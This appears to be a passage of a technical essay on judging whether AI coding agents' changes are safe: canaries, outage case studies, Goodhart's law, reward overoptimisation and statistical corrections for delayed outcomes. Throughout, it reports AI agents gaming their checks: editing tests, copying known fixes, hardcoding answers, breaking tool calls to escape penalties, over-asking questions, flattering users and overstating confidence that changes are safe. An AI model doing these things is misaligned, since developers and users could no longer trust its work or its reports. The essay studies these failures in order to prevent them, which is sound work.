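On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to the program. The code did not properly handle missing data, but it would run only when someone added a certain kind of policy. Nobody did so during the rollout, so the release reached every region without the faulty code running once. In the exposure formula, *f* stayed at zero throughout the rollout.

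On 12 June, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's database copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. One large region still took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover, because the restarting programs overloaded the database.

Google concludes that a feature flag, a switch for turning on new code in a few places first, would have caught the fault before production. That seems likely only if the trial had also included a policy with blank fields. Google's other remedy, rolling out policy data gradually as well, would have limited the damage even if nobody had thought to test blank fields.

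Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had an outage on 5 December 2025 after making a change without a staged rollout (Cloudflare, 2025). Engineers were gradually rolling out a larger memory buffer to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so they turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. This triggered a bug that had been in older software for years. The outage affected websites that carried about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic and lasted about 25 minutes.

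The policy and the switched-off tool triggered the two outages, but the faulty code came from earlier changes. A rule that labels the most recent change as the cause would therefore penalize the wrong one. If an agent had written Google's quota check, a developer who labeled it on 11 June would have marked it safe.

Cloudflare says in its 2026 account of the repairs that it now releases high-risk configuration changes in stages, with automatic health checks and rollback. In one system, changes go to free customers first. This protects paying customers, but the early stages can't test any features that only paying customers use. Microsoft made a related repair to Azure Front Door, its system for routing web traffic. It added stages with longer observation periods and made servers process new configurations synchronously, which should make a bad configuration fail while the health check is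 still running instead of after it has passed.

### Four harms that a good canary can miss

Suppose a new version of the checkout service leaks 100 megabytes of memory an hour, and each server has eight gigabytes to spare. The first server will crash after about 80 hours. An hour-long canary would lose too little memory for anyone to notice, and a rollout on Amazon's minimum waits would finish after 28 hours, with 2.8 gigabytes lost and no crash. Comparing the growth in memory use on the canary with that on control servers started at the same time would reveal the leak within hours. If the team releases every day, each release restarts the servers, so the crash may not appear until the team stops releasing for a four-day holiday.

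If the agent breaks the program that prepares the shop's quarterly tax return, a one-day canary has about a one-in-90 chance of including a run of it, and a three-day rollout has about a one-in-30 chance. Having more customers doesn't improve the odds, because the program still runs only once a quarter. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, but for rare jobs the interval between runs matters more. The shop would do better to run the new code on last quarter's records and compare the result with the return it filed.

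**Silent data corruption.** If the new code saves the wrong tax rate with each order, it returns no errors and may even run faster. Both groups of servers read the same records, so comparing them may show no difference, and can even favor the faulty version. Dauginis and Chen describe incompatible changes to the format of shared data that left the canary servers with lower error rates than the old servers, which couldn't read the new format. CloudKitchens now also tracks whole customer operations across several services, which would reveal failing orders. Catching the wrong tax rate would require recalculating the tax independently, and without that check a longer rollout would only damage more records.

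The support agent might give a plausible but wrong answer, such as telling a customer that she can return a blender within 60 days when the limit is 30. The monitoring system records a fast, successful response. The customer finds out six weeks later, when the shop refuses the return. A staged rollout that lasts longer than six weeks might show a rise in complaints, but only if the team can connect them to the version that gave the answer.

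People can check a sample of answers sooner. To detect a rise in wrong answers from 2% to 4%, with the same statistical error rates as before, reviewers would have to judge about 1,140 answers from each version. At two minutes an answer, that is 76 hours of work, and the reviewers must know the returns policy well enough to spot the mistake. Customers' ratings arrive faster and cost nothing, but a customer who has just received good news has no reason to give a bad rating. In 2025, OpenAI had to roll back a GPT-4o update that users who tried it before release had liked.

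## What changes when an agent is trained on the fast signal

CI, canaries and staged rollouts test a change after the agent has finished it. When a developer trains the agent on the results, the agent starts writing different changes, and a signal that correlated with safety in past records may stop doing so. The risk depends on whether the developer uses the signal as a gate, a reward or a label.

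### Gate, reward and label

A gate determines which finished changes go out. If the shop merges only pull requests that pass CI, the agent writes the same code as before, but some of it isn't merged. A reward affects how the agent writes code, because training makes any behaviour that raised the score more common, whether or not anyone intended it. A label is a result the developer uses to score the agent's claims about its work. If the agent gives the tax fix a 97% chance of being safe, the developer compares that number with the label.

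A crude gate can be worth having even if it lets some harmful changes through and blocks some sound ones. In the earlier invented comparison, the old agent passed CI on 80% of its changes and the new agent on 95%. Blocking every change that failed CI would raise the share of shipped changes that were safe from 88% to 95% for the old agent, but only from 86.6% to 88% for the new one. Per hundred tasks, about 11 harmful changes from the new agent would get past the gate, compared with four from the old one. If the new agent's high pass rate came from training on CI, that training made its changes slightly less safe and removed most of the gate's value.

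A gate can also weaken without any training if the agent is allowed repeated attempts. Suppose the agent can't do a task correctly, so every attempt is harmful, and CI wrongly passes one attempt in ten. If the developer generates 20 independent attempts and merges the first that passes, the developer merges a harmful change 88% of the time.

A reward can make an agent worse at its job. Cognition, the company behind Devin, and its partner Applied Compute trained a model to find bugs in code changes, and wanted it to be both accurate and fast. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports that when they rewarded both from the start, the model tended to become extremely fast but shallow, and missed real bugs. They got a better model by rewarding accuracy alone for most of the training, then adding a penalty for slowness in a shorter second phase. If they had used the same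 speed target as a gate instead, it would only have discarded slow reports.

### Scoring a safety claim on CI results

Now suppose the developer asks the agent for the probability *q* that its change is safe. Nobody wants to wait 90 days, so the developer scores the answer against the CI result *C*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A common choice is the Brier score, (*q* − *C*)², where lower is better. If the change has a probability *π* of passing CI, the expected score is

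$$E[(q - C)^2] = \pi(1-q)^2 + (1-\pi)q^2 = (q - \pi)^2 + \pi(1 - \pi).$$

The agent can't affect the last term by changing its answer, and the squared term before it is zero only when *q* = *π*. The agent therefore gets its best expected score by reporting *π*, the change's chance of passing CI, however likely the change is to do harm. If the true probability that the change is safe is *s*, the agent overclaims by *π* − *s*. The new agent overclaims by 0.95 − 0.866 = 0.084 on average.

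Under this scoring, an honest agent would do worse than one that overclaims. If an agent knew only its own averages and reported 86.6% every time, its expected Brier score would be 0.0546, while an agent that reported 95% would get a better 0.0475. Training would therefore push the honest agent to overclaim. A calibration chart would then look perfect, because 95% of the changes that the agent called 95% safe would pass CI.

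The agent that fixed the tax bug already knew its test results when it wrote "Safe to ship", so *π* was either 1 or 0. An agent in that position does best by claiming 100% for every change that passed and 0% for every change that failed. Its claims are then 12 points too high for passed changes and 60 points too low for failed ones. The average overclaim is still 0.95 × 12 − 0.05 × 60 = 8.4 points.

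Subtracting 8.4 points from every claim would work only for this version of the agent. The old agent passed CI less often than it was safe, so the same training would have taught it to underclaim by eight points. The developer needs matured outcomes to learn the size or even the direction of the error. Hathidara's household agent didn't have this problem because the simulator scored its confidence against the real result of each attempt.

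The agent also influences the event it is predicting. If the Brier score were its only reward, it could break the build on purpose, report a 0% chance of passing and get a perfect score. The developer would have to reward working code separately.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant later distinguished four ways this happens, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The four call for different responses, so it helps to know which one is occurring.

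The mildest is selection on noise. Suppose the shop gives 20 checkpoints of its support agent a one-day canary each and keeps the one with the best score. The winner is probably better than average, but it was probably lucky too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the true quality *X* to expect behind a measured score *x̂*. If quality and measurement error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, it is

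$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = E[X] + (\hat{x} - E[X])\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the error has three times the variance of true quality, a checkpoint that scores eight points above average is, on average, only about two points better. The shop will gain less than the score suggested, but it still made a good choice, because under this formula expected quality always rises with the score.

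Another failure appears only at extreme values. If the checkout program looks up the tax rate once a minute instead of once per order, it runs faster and rarely uses an outdated rate. An agent rewarded for speed might then store the rate for a year, which saves almost no more time and charges customers the wrong tax after the next rate change. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a scorer that, for one day, would have given a perfect mark to an agent that answered a search task by returning the entire repository, because it rewarded agents for leaving out nothing relevant.

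*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows mathematically that the effect of pushing for higher scores depends on how measurement errors are distributed. If the errors are normally distributed, higher scores still bring true gains, but smaller ones than expected. If huge errors are more common than huge true gains, in a sense the paper makes precise, then among the very highest scores, a higher score goes with lower true value.

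A third failure occurs when an agent improves the signal without improving whatever made it predict the outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* gives the example of sending notifications every seven days to raise seven-day engagement. Past experiments might show that seven-day engagement correlates with 60-day engagement, presumably because people who like the product keep using it. A notification brings people back on day seven without making them like the product more. Similarly, a coding agent could lower a canary's error rate by adding automatic retries. Earlier fixes lowered it by removing faults, but retries leave the fault in the code.

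Finally, the agent may game the measurement itself. For example, it could make the checkout program report success whenever a payment fails, so that the canary records no errors. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports similar behaviour in training. Before its developers added defences, agents edited test files in 2.4% to 19.4% of cases and read the repository's history, which can contain the official fix, in 4.6% to 20.5%. In another 1.9% they downloaded the fix. The developers then hid the tests until grading, collapsed the history into one commit and blocked the downloads. Training strengthens such exploits even if the agent finds them by accident, because they earn the same reward as planned ones.

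*The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats gaming as one kind of false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. Most false positives occur because the tests check too little, and measures against gaming don't fix that. For example, blocking access to the official fix doesn't improve a test suite that never changes the delivery address twice.

More data helps only with noise, so a larger canary would measure the retries' lower error rate more precisely but still miss the fault. Combining signals helps less than it might seem to, because, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out, an average of test results, style checks and ratings is just another number to optimise. It also cites a theorem that, under certain assumptions, if neither of two rewards is constant, optimising one can reduce the other. A constant reward would be useless for training. However, the theorem applies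 to agents that can choose any mixture of available actions. Real agents have limited permissions and search time, so an imperfect signal may still be safe to use for a while.

### From reward models to coding agents

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement of how long training on a fast signal keeps improving the real outcome. They studied chatbots trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains on the reward model's scores. Having people judge the chatbot's answers at every step would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of the humans. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised language models against the smaller ones, and checked the answers with the large one.

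The true score first rose and then fell, while the score that the language model was optimising kept going up. For the simplest method, which generates *n* answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the true gain followed

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here *d* measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of a standard statistical distance), and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different curve with the same rise and fall. The simple noise in the formula for canary scores can't explain a fall, so some more harmful effect was also present. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better true scores. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point did no more than stopping training early would have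 done.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) models how the amount of feedback limits the gain from optimisation. The best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. Doubling the gain therefore means raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Training past the best achievable gain can't make up for missing feedback and risks making things worse. In the paper's experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge, this law explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

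The rise and fall seen in the 2022 models also appears in more recent work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a model on medical questions, with lists of criteria as the reward. The model's true score on a harder test peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps, then declined while its score on the criteria climbed to 72%.

The most careful experiment on coding agents so far is in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues started with SWE-Gym, a collection of real GitHub issues in which hidden tests decide the reward. Two language models examined the tests, and a suspected error counted only if running code confirmed it. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had a test that rejected correct fixes. The researchers then trained a nine-billion-parameter model three times on each of several 512-task sets. The original and audited sets were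 equally difficult.

| Training tasks | Solved on SWE-bench Verified | Solved on SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, with never-solved tasks replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show how performance changed afterward. On a separate set of 100 development tasks, models trained on the original tasks peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while models trained on audited tasks finished at 53.0%. Models trained on the set without never-solved tasks earned the highest reward during training but averaged no better on the two benchmarks than models trained on the original set, so a developer who chose a run by its training reward would have picked the wrong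 one.

The training method compares eight attempts at the same task, and the model learns only when their rewards differ. Tests that reject every attempt therefore have almost no effect, but tests that reject only some correct fixes do damage. In one task, the issue asked for a warning that a data format was being phased out, but the hidden test accepted only the maintainers' exact sentence. All eight attempts in one group added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording, so the model was being trained to guess the maintainers' sentence.

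So the decline here had little to do with gaming the tests. Zhang and colleagues found that about 26% of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong, and they wrote extra tests that caught a quarter of them. Training with the extra tests barely changed the model. In the two runs they could check, it passed those tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the model trained without them would have. When the model trained on the weaker tests, the share of its passing patches that the extra tests rejected stayed at about 19% on those tasks throughout training. This counts against the idea that an agent exploits weak tests more and more as training goes on, although 80 steps with a small model may be too few to show it.

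Other evidence is less reassuring. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that training a coding model partly on problems with weak tests could leave it stuck with poor strategies or make training collapse. In *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), agents built 30 large programs, such as databases and an operating-system kernel. They could run tests of individual features but not the hidden tests that combined those features. Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's scores were 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. Extra rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it. The worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only a fifth of the variation.

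Zhao and colleagues call this gap reward hacking, but that term seems too strong. An agent that honestly tries and fails to make its features work together leaves the same gap, and weaker models, which fail more often, had larger gaps. Some cases are clearly reward hacking, though. For example, one agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table of stored answers.

Optimising a score doesn't always encourage cheating. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), each generation of agents rewrote the software around the model, and a numerical grade decided which rewrites survived. Cheating became less common from one generation to the next on a kind of programming task that the grade didn't cover. The experiment can't show which rewrites caused the decline. All these studies of coding agents also use a better test or check in place of the true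 outcome, so none of them measures incidents after release.

### Cursor's real-time training of Composer

Most of Composer's training takes place in simulated coding sessions. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues explained that Cursor also trains it on users' reactions because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it, and real sessions remove the error that comes from simulating the user.

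Each five-hour cycle begins with a checkpoint that is already serving users. Cursor collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from their sessions and converts the users' responses into rewards, which it uses to adjust the model. The new checkpoint must pass a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, before it replaces the old one. Because user feedback is so noisy, each update needs a very large batch.

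Cursor compared the results for Composer 1.5 in an A/B test:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or how long an edit had to persist. In the post *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a similar measure, Keep Rate, which is the fraction of the agent's changes that remain after fixed intervals. They also have a language model read the user's next message to judge whether the agent did its job. It probably did if the user moves on to another feature, and probably didn't if the user pastes in an error report.

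Composer found two ways to cheat. One was to issue broken tool calls on purpose. Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer therefore learned to break the call when it was likely to fail at a task. If a success earns 1 and a failure −1, an honest attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while a discarded example counts as 0. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Anyone who leaves changes that never shipped out of an agent's safety record faces the same problem.

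The other hack was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so Composer couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Such questions are often appropriate. For example, an agent might ask whether delivery charges are taxable before fixing the double tax. But because of a quirk in the reward, Composer kept benefiting from more questions, however many it had already asked. It would have edited less and less if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

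### Whether real users catch the hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more to exploit, since it can target any part of the system that collects and scores feedback. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score. "Each attempted reward hack essentially becomes a bug report", they write, because real users want their work done.

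Early versions of Feng and colleagues' bug finder raised too many false alarms. Coworkers who tried it complained, and the team changed the reward to put more weight on being right when it reported a bug. A developer can check a reported bug in a minute and is annoyed if it isn't there. But nobody complains about a bug the tool missed, because nobody knows about it yet. To teach the model about missed bugs, Feng and colleagues relied on past changes whose bugs were known because someone had later fixed them.

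Composer's clarifying questions are a less convincing example than they seem. They irritate users within minutes, so users should have exposed them easily, but Cursor caught them by watching a graph of how often the model edited code. Developers can monitor simulated training in the same way. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in simulation, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal. Cursor monitors for such habits and adds rewards to correct them, without waiting for users to complain.

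The argument also assumes that the person giving feedback will notice the harm, and soon. An engineer who asks for the tax fix sees that the total is right and moves on, which counts in the agent's favour. The customers in another country who pay the wrong tax aren't using Cursor, so they can't give feedback. If the fix breaks the quarterly return, the engineer may not find out until Cursor has released hundreds of newer checkpoints. Until then, the faulty edit stays in the codebase and looks like a success.

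Suppose that out of every 100 changes an agent makes, four contain a fault that the user notices within an hour and one contains a fault that takes weeks to appear. After training, only one contains a fault that the user notices quickly, but five contain a slow one, perhaps because the agent now answers faster by no longer checking which other programs use the function it edits. Complaints fall by three quarters, more edits survive the first day and users wait less, so all the measures in Cursor's table would improve. But the number of harmful changes rises from five to six.

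Cursor's argument therefore holds for harms that users notice quickly and can blame on the agent. Feedback within the hour misses harms that appear later, just as a simulation does, and the model trains on that feedback every day.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Users can even prefer the harmful behaviour at first, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

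OpenAI's update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI had found these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Its early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effects, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed.

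Before release, the model went through several checks:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt "slightly off" |
| A specific evaluation for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI followed its A/B test results despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The test could hardly have settled the matter, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The new reward had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so a favourable result was partly a sign that the training had worked. Because OpenAI used much the same signal to train the model and to decide whether to release it, the test couldn't catch a fault that improved that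 signal.

OpenAI saw within two days of the full release that something was wrong. On Sunday night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Real use did expose the problem, which fits Cursor's argument. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and the flattery was obvious enough for the company to notice it quickly. A subtler shift, such as advice that makes people a little more dependent on the model each month, might have looked like rising satisfaction for much longer.

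OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It also promised to block future releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

A coding agent can flatter the engineer in the last line of its report. The engineer hopes to read "safe to ship", and a message that lists three untested cases is less welcome, even if it is more accurate. An agent trained on the engineer's reaction will probably learn to leave those cases out.

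## Correcting fast labels when the outcomes arrive

The engineer who asked for the tax fix may be happy with it for 80 days and then discover that it broke the quarterly return. By then the developer has trained the agent on the engineer's favourable first reaction. The discovery can still improve later training if the developer kept a record of what the agent claimed and which fast signals stood in for the outcome. How much it helps depends largely on how far the agent has changed in the meantime.

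### A record for each claim

The developer should save the claim before the release, because people tend to remember a prediction differently once they know how it turned out. For the tax fix, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for the tax fix |
|---|---|
| Claim | No wrong tax charge and no checkout outage longer than five minutes, with probability 0.97 |
| Window and conditions | 90 days from full release, in the countries the shop now serves, with at most twice last month's orders |
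| Agent version | The checkpoint, instructions and tools behind the claim |
| Code state | The exact commit, with its library versions and settings |
| Fast signals | CI failed once, then passed. The canary had no errors in 1,000 orders |
| Use of each signal | CI as a reward, the canary as a gate, a nightly tax recalculation as neither |
| Release history | 1% of customers on 3 March, everyone on 5 March, no rollback |
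| Outcome | Provisional until 3 June, then safe or harmful, with the evidence and the name of the person who judged it |

The developer will later need the entry on how it used each signal, because CI results that served as a reward are poor evidence that the reward worked. The outcome entry should keep every verdict with its date. If an accountant finds a wrong charge in May, the developer adds a new verdict and leaves the old one in place, so anyone can see which label each checkpoint was trained on.

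If an error surfaces on day 200, the agent's claim is still true, because it covered only 90 days. The developer should record the error anyway. If many errors surface that late, the 90-day window is too short.

### Provisional labels and old checkpoints

A developer may learn that a change was harmful on any day of the observation window, but can't confirm that it was safe until the window closes, so early tallies are misleading. Suppose that of 100 changes released on the same day, 13 will cause harm within 90 days, five of them in the first 30. On day 30, the only settled outcomes are the five harmful ones. A developer who trains only on settled outcomes would see only failures, while one who counts the other 95 changes as safe would estimate the safety rate at 95% instead of 87%.

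A better provisional label is a probability that rises with each day without harm. If *F*(*t*) is the share of changes that cause harm by day *t*, a change with no harm so far has probability

$$P(\text{safe for 90 days} \mid \text{no harm by day } t) = \frac{1 - F(90)}{1 - F(t)}.$$

In this example the label starts at 0.87, rises to 87/95 (about 0.92) after 30 days without harm, and becomes 1 on day 90. If harm appears, it drops to 0. When comparing two agents, a developer can avoid the problem by counting only changes whose window has closed.

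Correcting a stored label doesn't undo the training that used it, since every later checkpoint inherits the effect. At Cursor's pace of one checkpoint every five hours, a 90-day outcome that arrives today is for a change made by the agent 432 checkpoints ago. The developer could try giving more weight to old episodes that resemble the current agent's behaviour, but the weights soon become extreme. If the current agent is 5% more likely than the old one to make each of 100 choices in an episode, that episode would get a weight of about 130.

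Old outcomes are more useful for correcting the rule that turns fast signals into labels. If only 88% of the old changes that passed CI turned out to be safe, the next change that passes can start with a label of 0.88 instead of 1. This assumes that the current agent's passing changes are as likely to be safe as the old agent's were.

### Changes with no outcome under full release

The claim about the tax fix began, "If this commit goes out to all customers". If a reviewer rejects the change, nothing tests that claim, so the outcome should be recorded as "not released". Suppose the agent makes 100 such claims, the team releases 80 of the changes, and 72 of those prove safe. Between 72% and 92% of all 100 would have been safe, depending on the 20 that never shipped. The 90% rate for released changes is probably too high for all 100 if the reviewers reject mostly bad code.

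A rollback also prevents the team from seeing what a full release would have done. Suppose a canary shows more failed requests than its control, and the team rolls the change back after ten minutes. A full release might have caused an outage, or the alarm might have been false. The record should contain the canary's result and the rollback, and mark the outcome of a full release as unknown. But if the canary charges the wrong tax on an order, that already disproves the claim that the change works correctly, because the same order would have gone wrong in a full release.

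Recording "no incident" after each rollback would mislead a model trained on the records. If the team rolls back 100 changes that failed their canaries, and none causes an incident, the model would learn that failing a canary is a sign of safety. The more reliably the team rolls back bad changes, the stronger this false pattern becomes. Engineers can investigate a random sample of the rollbacks to estimate how many alarms were real, but even when they confirm a fault, they still don't know how much harm it would have done.

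### Prediction-powered inference

Most changes at any moment have fast signals but no matured outcome. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is a statistical method that combines the two kinds of evidence. It uses the matured outcomes to measure the fast signal's error and corrects the estimate for all changes accordingly. The formula in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), rearranged for CI results, is

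$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{matured}} + \lambda\left(\bar{C}_{\text{waiting}} - \bar{C}_{\text{matured}}\right).$$

The first term is the share of matured changes (those whose outcomes have arrived) that were safe. The two *C* terms are the CI pass rates among changes still waiting for an outcome and among matured changes. The weight *λ* controls how strongly the estimate responds to a difference between these pass rates. If the matured changes are a random sample, the pass rates differ only by chance, so the estimate is right on average for any weight fixed in advance, however badly CI predicts harm.

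The new agent from the earlier example has made 10,000 changes, of which 500 have matured outcomes. Its changes pass CI 95% of the time. The share that is safe is 88% among changes that pass and 60% among those that fail, so the true safety rate is 86.6%.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Count every CI pass as safe | 95.0% | 0.2 points |
| Use the 500 matured outcomes alone | 86.6% | 1.52 points |
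| PPI with full weight (*λ* = 1) | 86.6% | 1.67 points |
| PPI with the best weight (*λ* ≈ 0.27) | 86.6% | 1.50 points |

Counting CI passes gives a very precise estimate that is 8.4 points too high. PPI removes this error, but at full weight it is less precise than an estimate that ignores CI. For example, suppose that by chance only 93% of the 500 matured changes passed CI, two points below the overall pass rate. About 430 of them, or 86.0%, would then be safe. Full weight adds the whole two points, giving 88.0%. But the safe rate is only 28 points higher for changes that passed than for those that failed, so a two-point shortfall in the pass rate lowers the safe rate by only about half a point. The best weight adds that half point, giving 86.5%.

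The standard errors come from the variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - 2\lambda\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y,C) + \lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C)}{500} + \frac{\lambda^2\,\mathrm{Var}(C)}{9{,}500},$$

with Var(*Y*) = 0.1160, Var(*C*) = 0.0475 and Cov(*Y*, *C*) = 0.0133. Even the best weight cuts the variance by only about 3%, which is worth roughly 16 extra matured outcomes. The reason is that CI results and safety have a correlation of just 0.18. A signal with a correlation of 0.7 would cut the variance by almost half.

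In practice the developer has to estimate the best weight from the data. *PPI++* (2023) introduced a version of PPI that does this. In its simulations, the method performed like full-weight PPI when the predictions were accurate and like the matured outcomes alone when the predictions were noisy. However, *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that because the weight is estimated, PPI++ beats the matured outcomes alone only if the correlation exceeds a threshold that depends on how many outcomes have matured. When the possible gain is 3%, even a small error from estimating the weight could cancel it.

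Developers also have to decide how many outcomes to wait for. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides sample-size formulas and warns that treating predictions as true outcomes makes a study look more powerful than it is. By the earlier calculation, detecting a rise in incidents from 3% to 4% takes about 5,300 changes from each agent. A signal that correlated with incidents as weakly as CI does here would reduce that number by only about 170, even with an unlimited number of changes still awaiting outcomes.

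The 500 outcomes are still enough to detect the overconfidence that training on CI can cause. If the agent's stated confidence averages 95%, the estimated average overconfidence is 8.4 points, plus or minus three. This estimate can correct the average, but it can't be used to identify which of the 9,500 changes still awaiting outcomes will do harm.

### When the correction fails

Chen's September 2026 comparison tested seven estimators in eleven simulated settings. Each estimates the difference between two randomised groups when only some outcomes have matured. The table shows the results for six of the estimators with 10,000 cases, a fifth of which had matured. A 95% interval should contain the true effect in about 95% of repeated experiments.

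| Estimator | Typical error when surrogacy holds (true effect 0.15) | Intervals containing the truth when 20% of the effect bypasses the surrogate | The same when 40% bypasses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matured outcomes alone | 0.071 | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Effect on the surrogate, rescaled | 0.027 | 81.9% | 5.7% |
| Surrogate index | 0.024 | 68.2% | 2.1% |
| PPI++ | 0.051 | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Weights from past experiments | 0.022 | 66.4% | 0.9% |
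| Weighting by the chance that an outcome matured, plus a prediction model | 0.051 | 95.6% | 95.6% |

The seventh estimator combines the surrogate index with PPI++, giving PPI++ more weight the more the two disagree. It was about twice as precise as an estimate from the matured outcomes alone when surrogacy held, but it kept part of the index's bias when 20% of the effect bypassed the surrogate.

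A surrogate index can save more time than PPI++, but it can be trusted only if surrogacy holds. In a simulated six-week experiment, a valid index was as precise after two and a half weeks as the full data were at the end, while PPI++ saved only about half a week. A developer would therefore want to test surrogacy before relying on the index. Chen's test checks whether the index and PPI++ estimates differ by more than chance would explain.

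The test often misses violations large enough to make the index's intervals unreliable. With 10,000 cases, when between 9% and 37% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the intervals contained the true value less than 90% of the time, but the test detected the violation in fewer than half of the experiments. When 20% of the effect bypassed the surrogate, the test detected the violation in only 13.6% of experiments. With 100,000 cases, the range moved to between 3% and 16%. A larger experiment makes the test more sensitive, but it also narrows the index's intervals, so a smaller bias is enough to leave the true value outside them. Chen determined these ranges for only one kind of violation.

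The same problem occurs in real data. The Hillstrom experiment randomly assigned 64,000 customers of a retailer to receive a marketing email or none. A visit to the website was the surrogate, and a purchase was the outcome. The emails brought in more visitors, but visitors who had received one were also more likely to buy (6.4% against 5.4%), which a count of visits can't measure. In each of 500 trials, Chen hid a random 80% of the outcomes and tried to recover the full-data result without them. The surrogate index's estimate was off by 24.9%, and its intervals contained the full-data result only 7.2% of the time. The test detected a problem in 11.4% of the trials. PPI++ was almost unbiased and its intervals were reliable, but it was only 3% more precise than using the matured outcomes alone.

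PPI++ intervals can be unreliable when outcomes are rare. In a sample of 30,000 users from an advertising experiment by Criteo, its 95% intervals contained the full-data result only 85% of the time. About two users in a thousand made a purchase, and the control group was small, so the control group's matured outcomes contained fewer than two purchases on average. Incidents can be just as rare. If two changes in a thousand cause a serious outage, 500 matured outcomes will contain about one outage.

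Drift is a more basic problem for agent training. PPI needs a random sample of matured outcomes, but the first outcomes to mature are those of the oldest changes, which come from the oldest checkpoints. Chen simulated this by revealing only the earliest fifth of the outcomes. When the mix of cases changed over time but the relationship between signals and outcome stayed the same, using the matured outcomes alone underestimated the effect by 47%, PPI++ underestimated it by 5%, and the surrogate index hardly underestimated it at all. An agent that receives more payment tasks each month would create this kind of drift, and recording the type of task would help correct for it.

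When the effect in the simulation grew over time through a path that bypassed the surrogate, every estimator underestimated it by at least a third. An agent that learns a harmful new behavior during training creates this kind of drift. The early outcomes don't reflect the new behavior, so reweighting them cannot reveal it.

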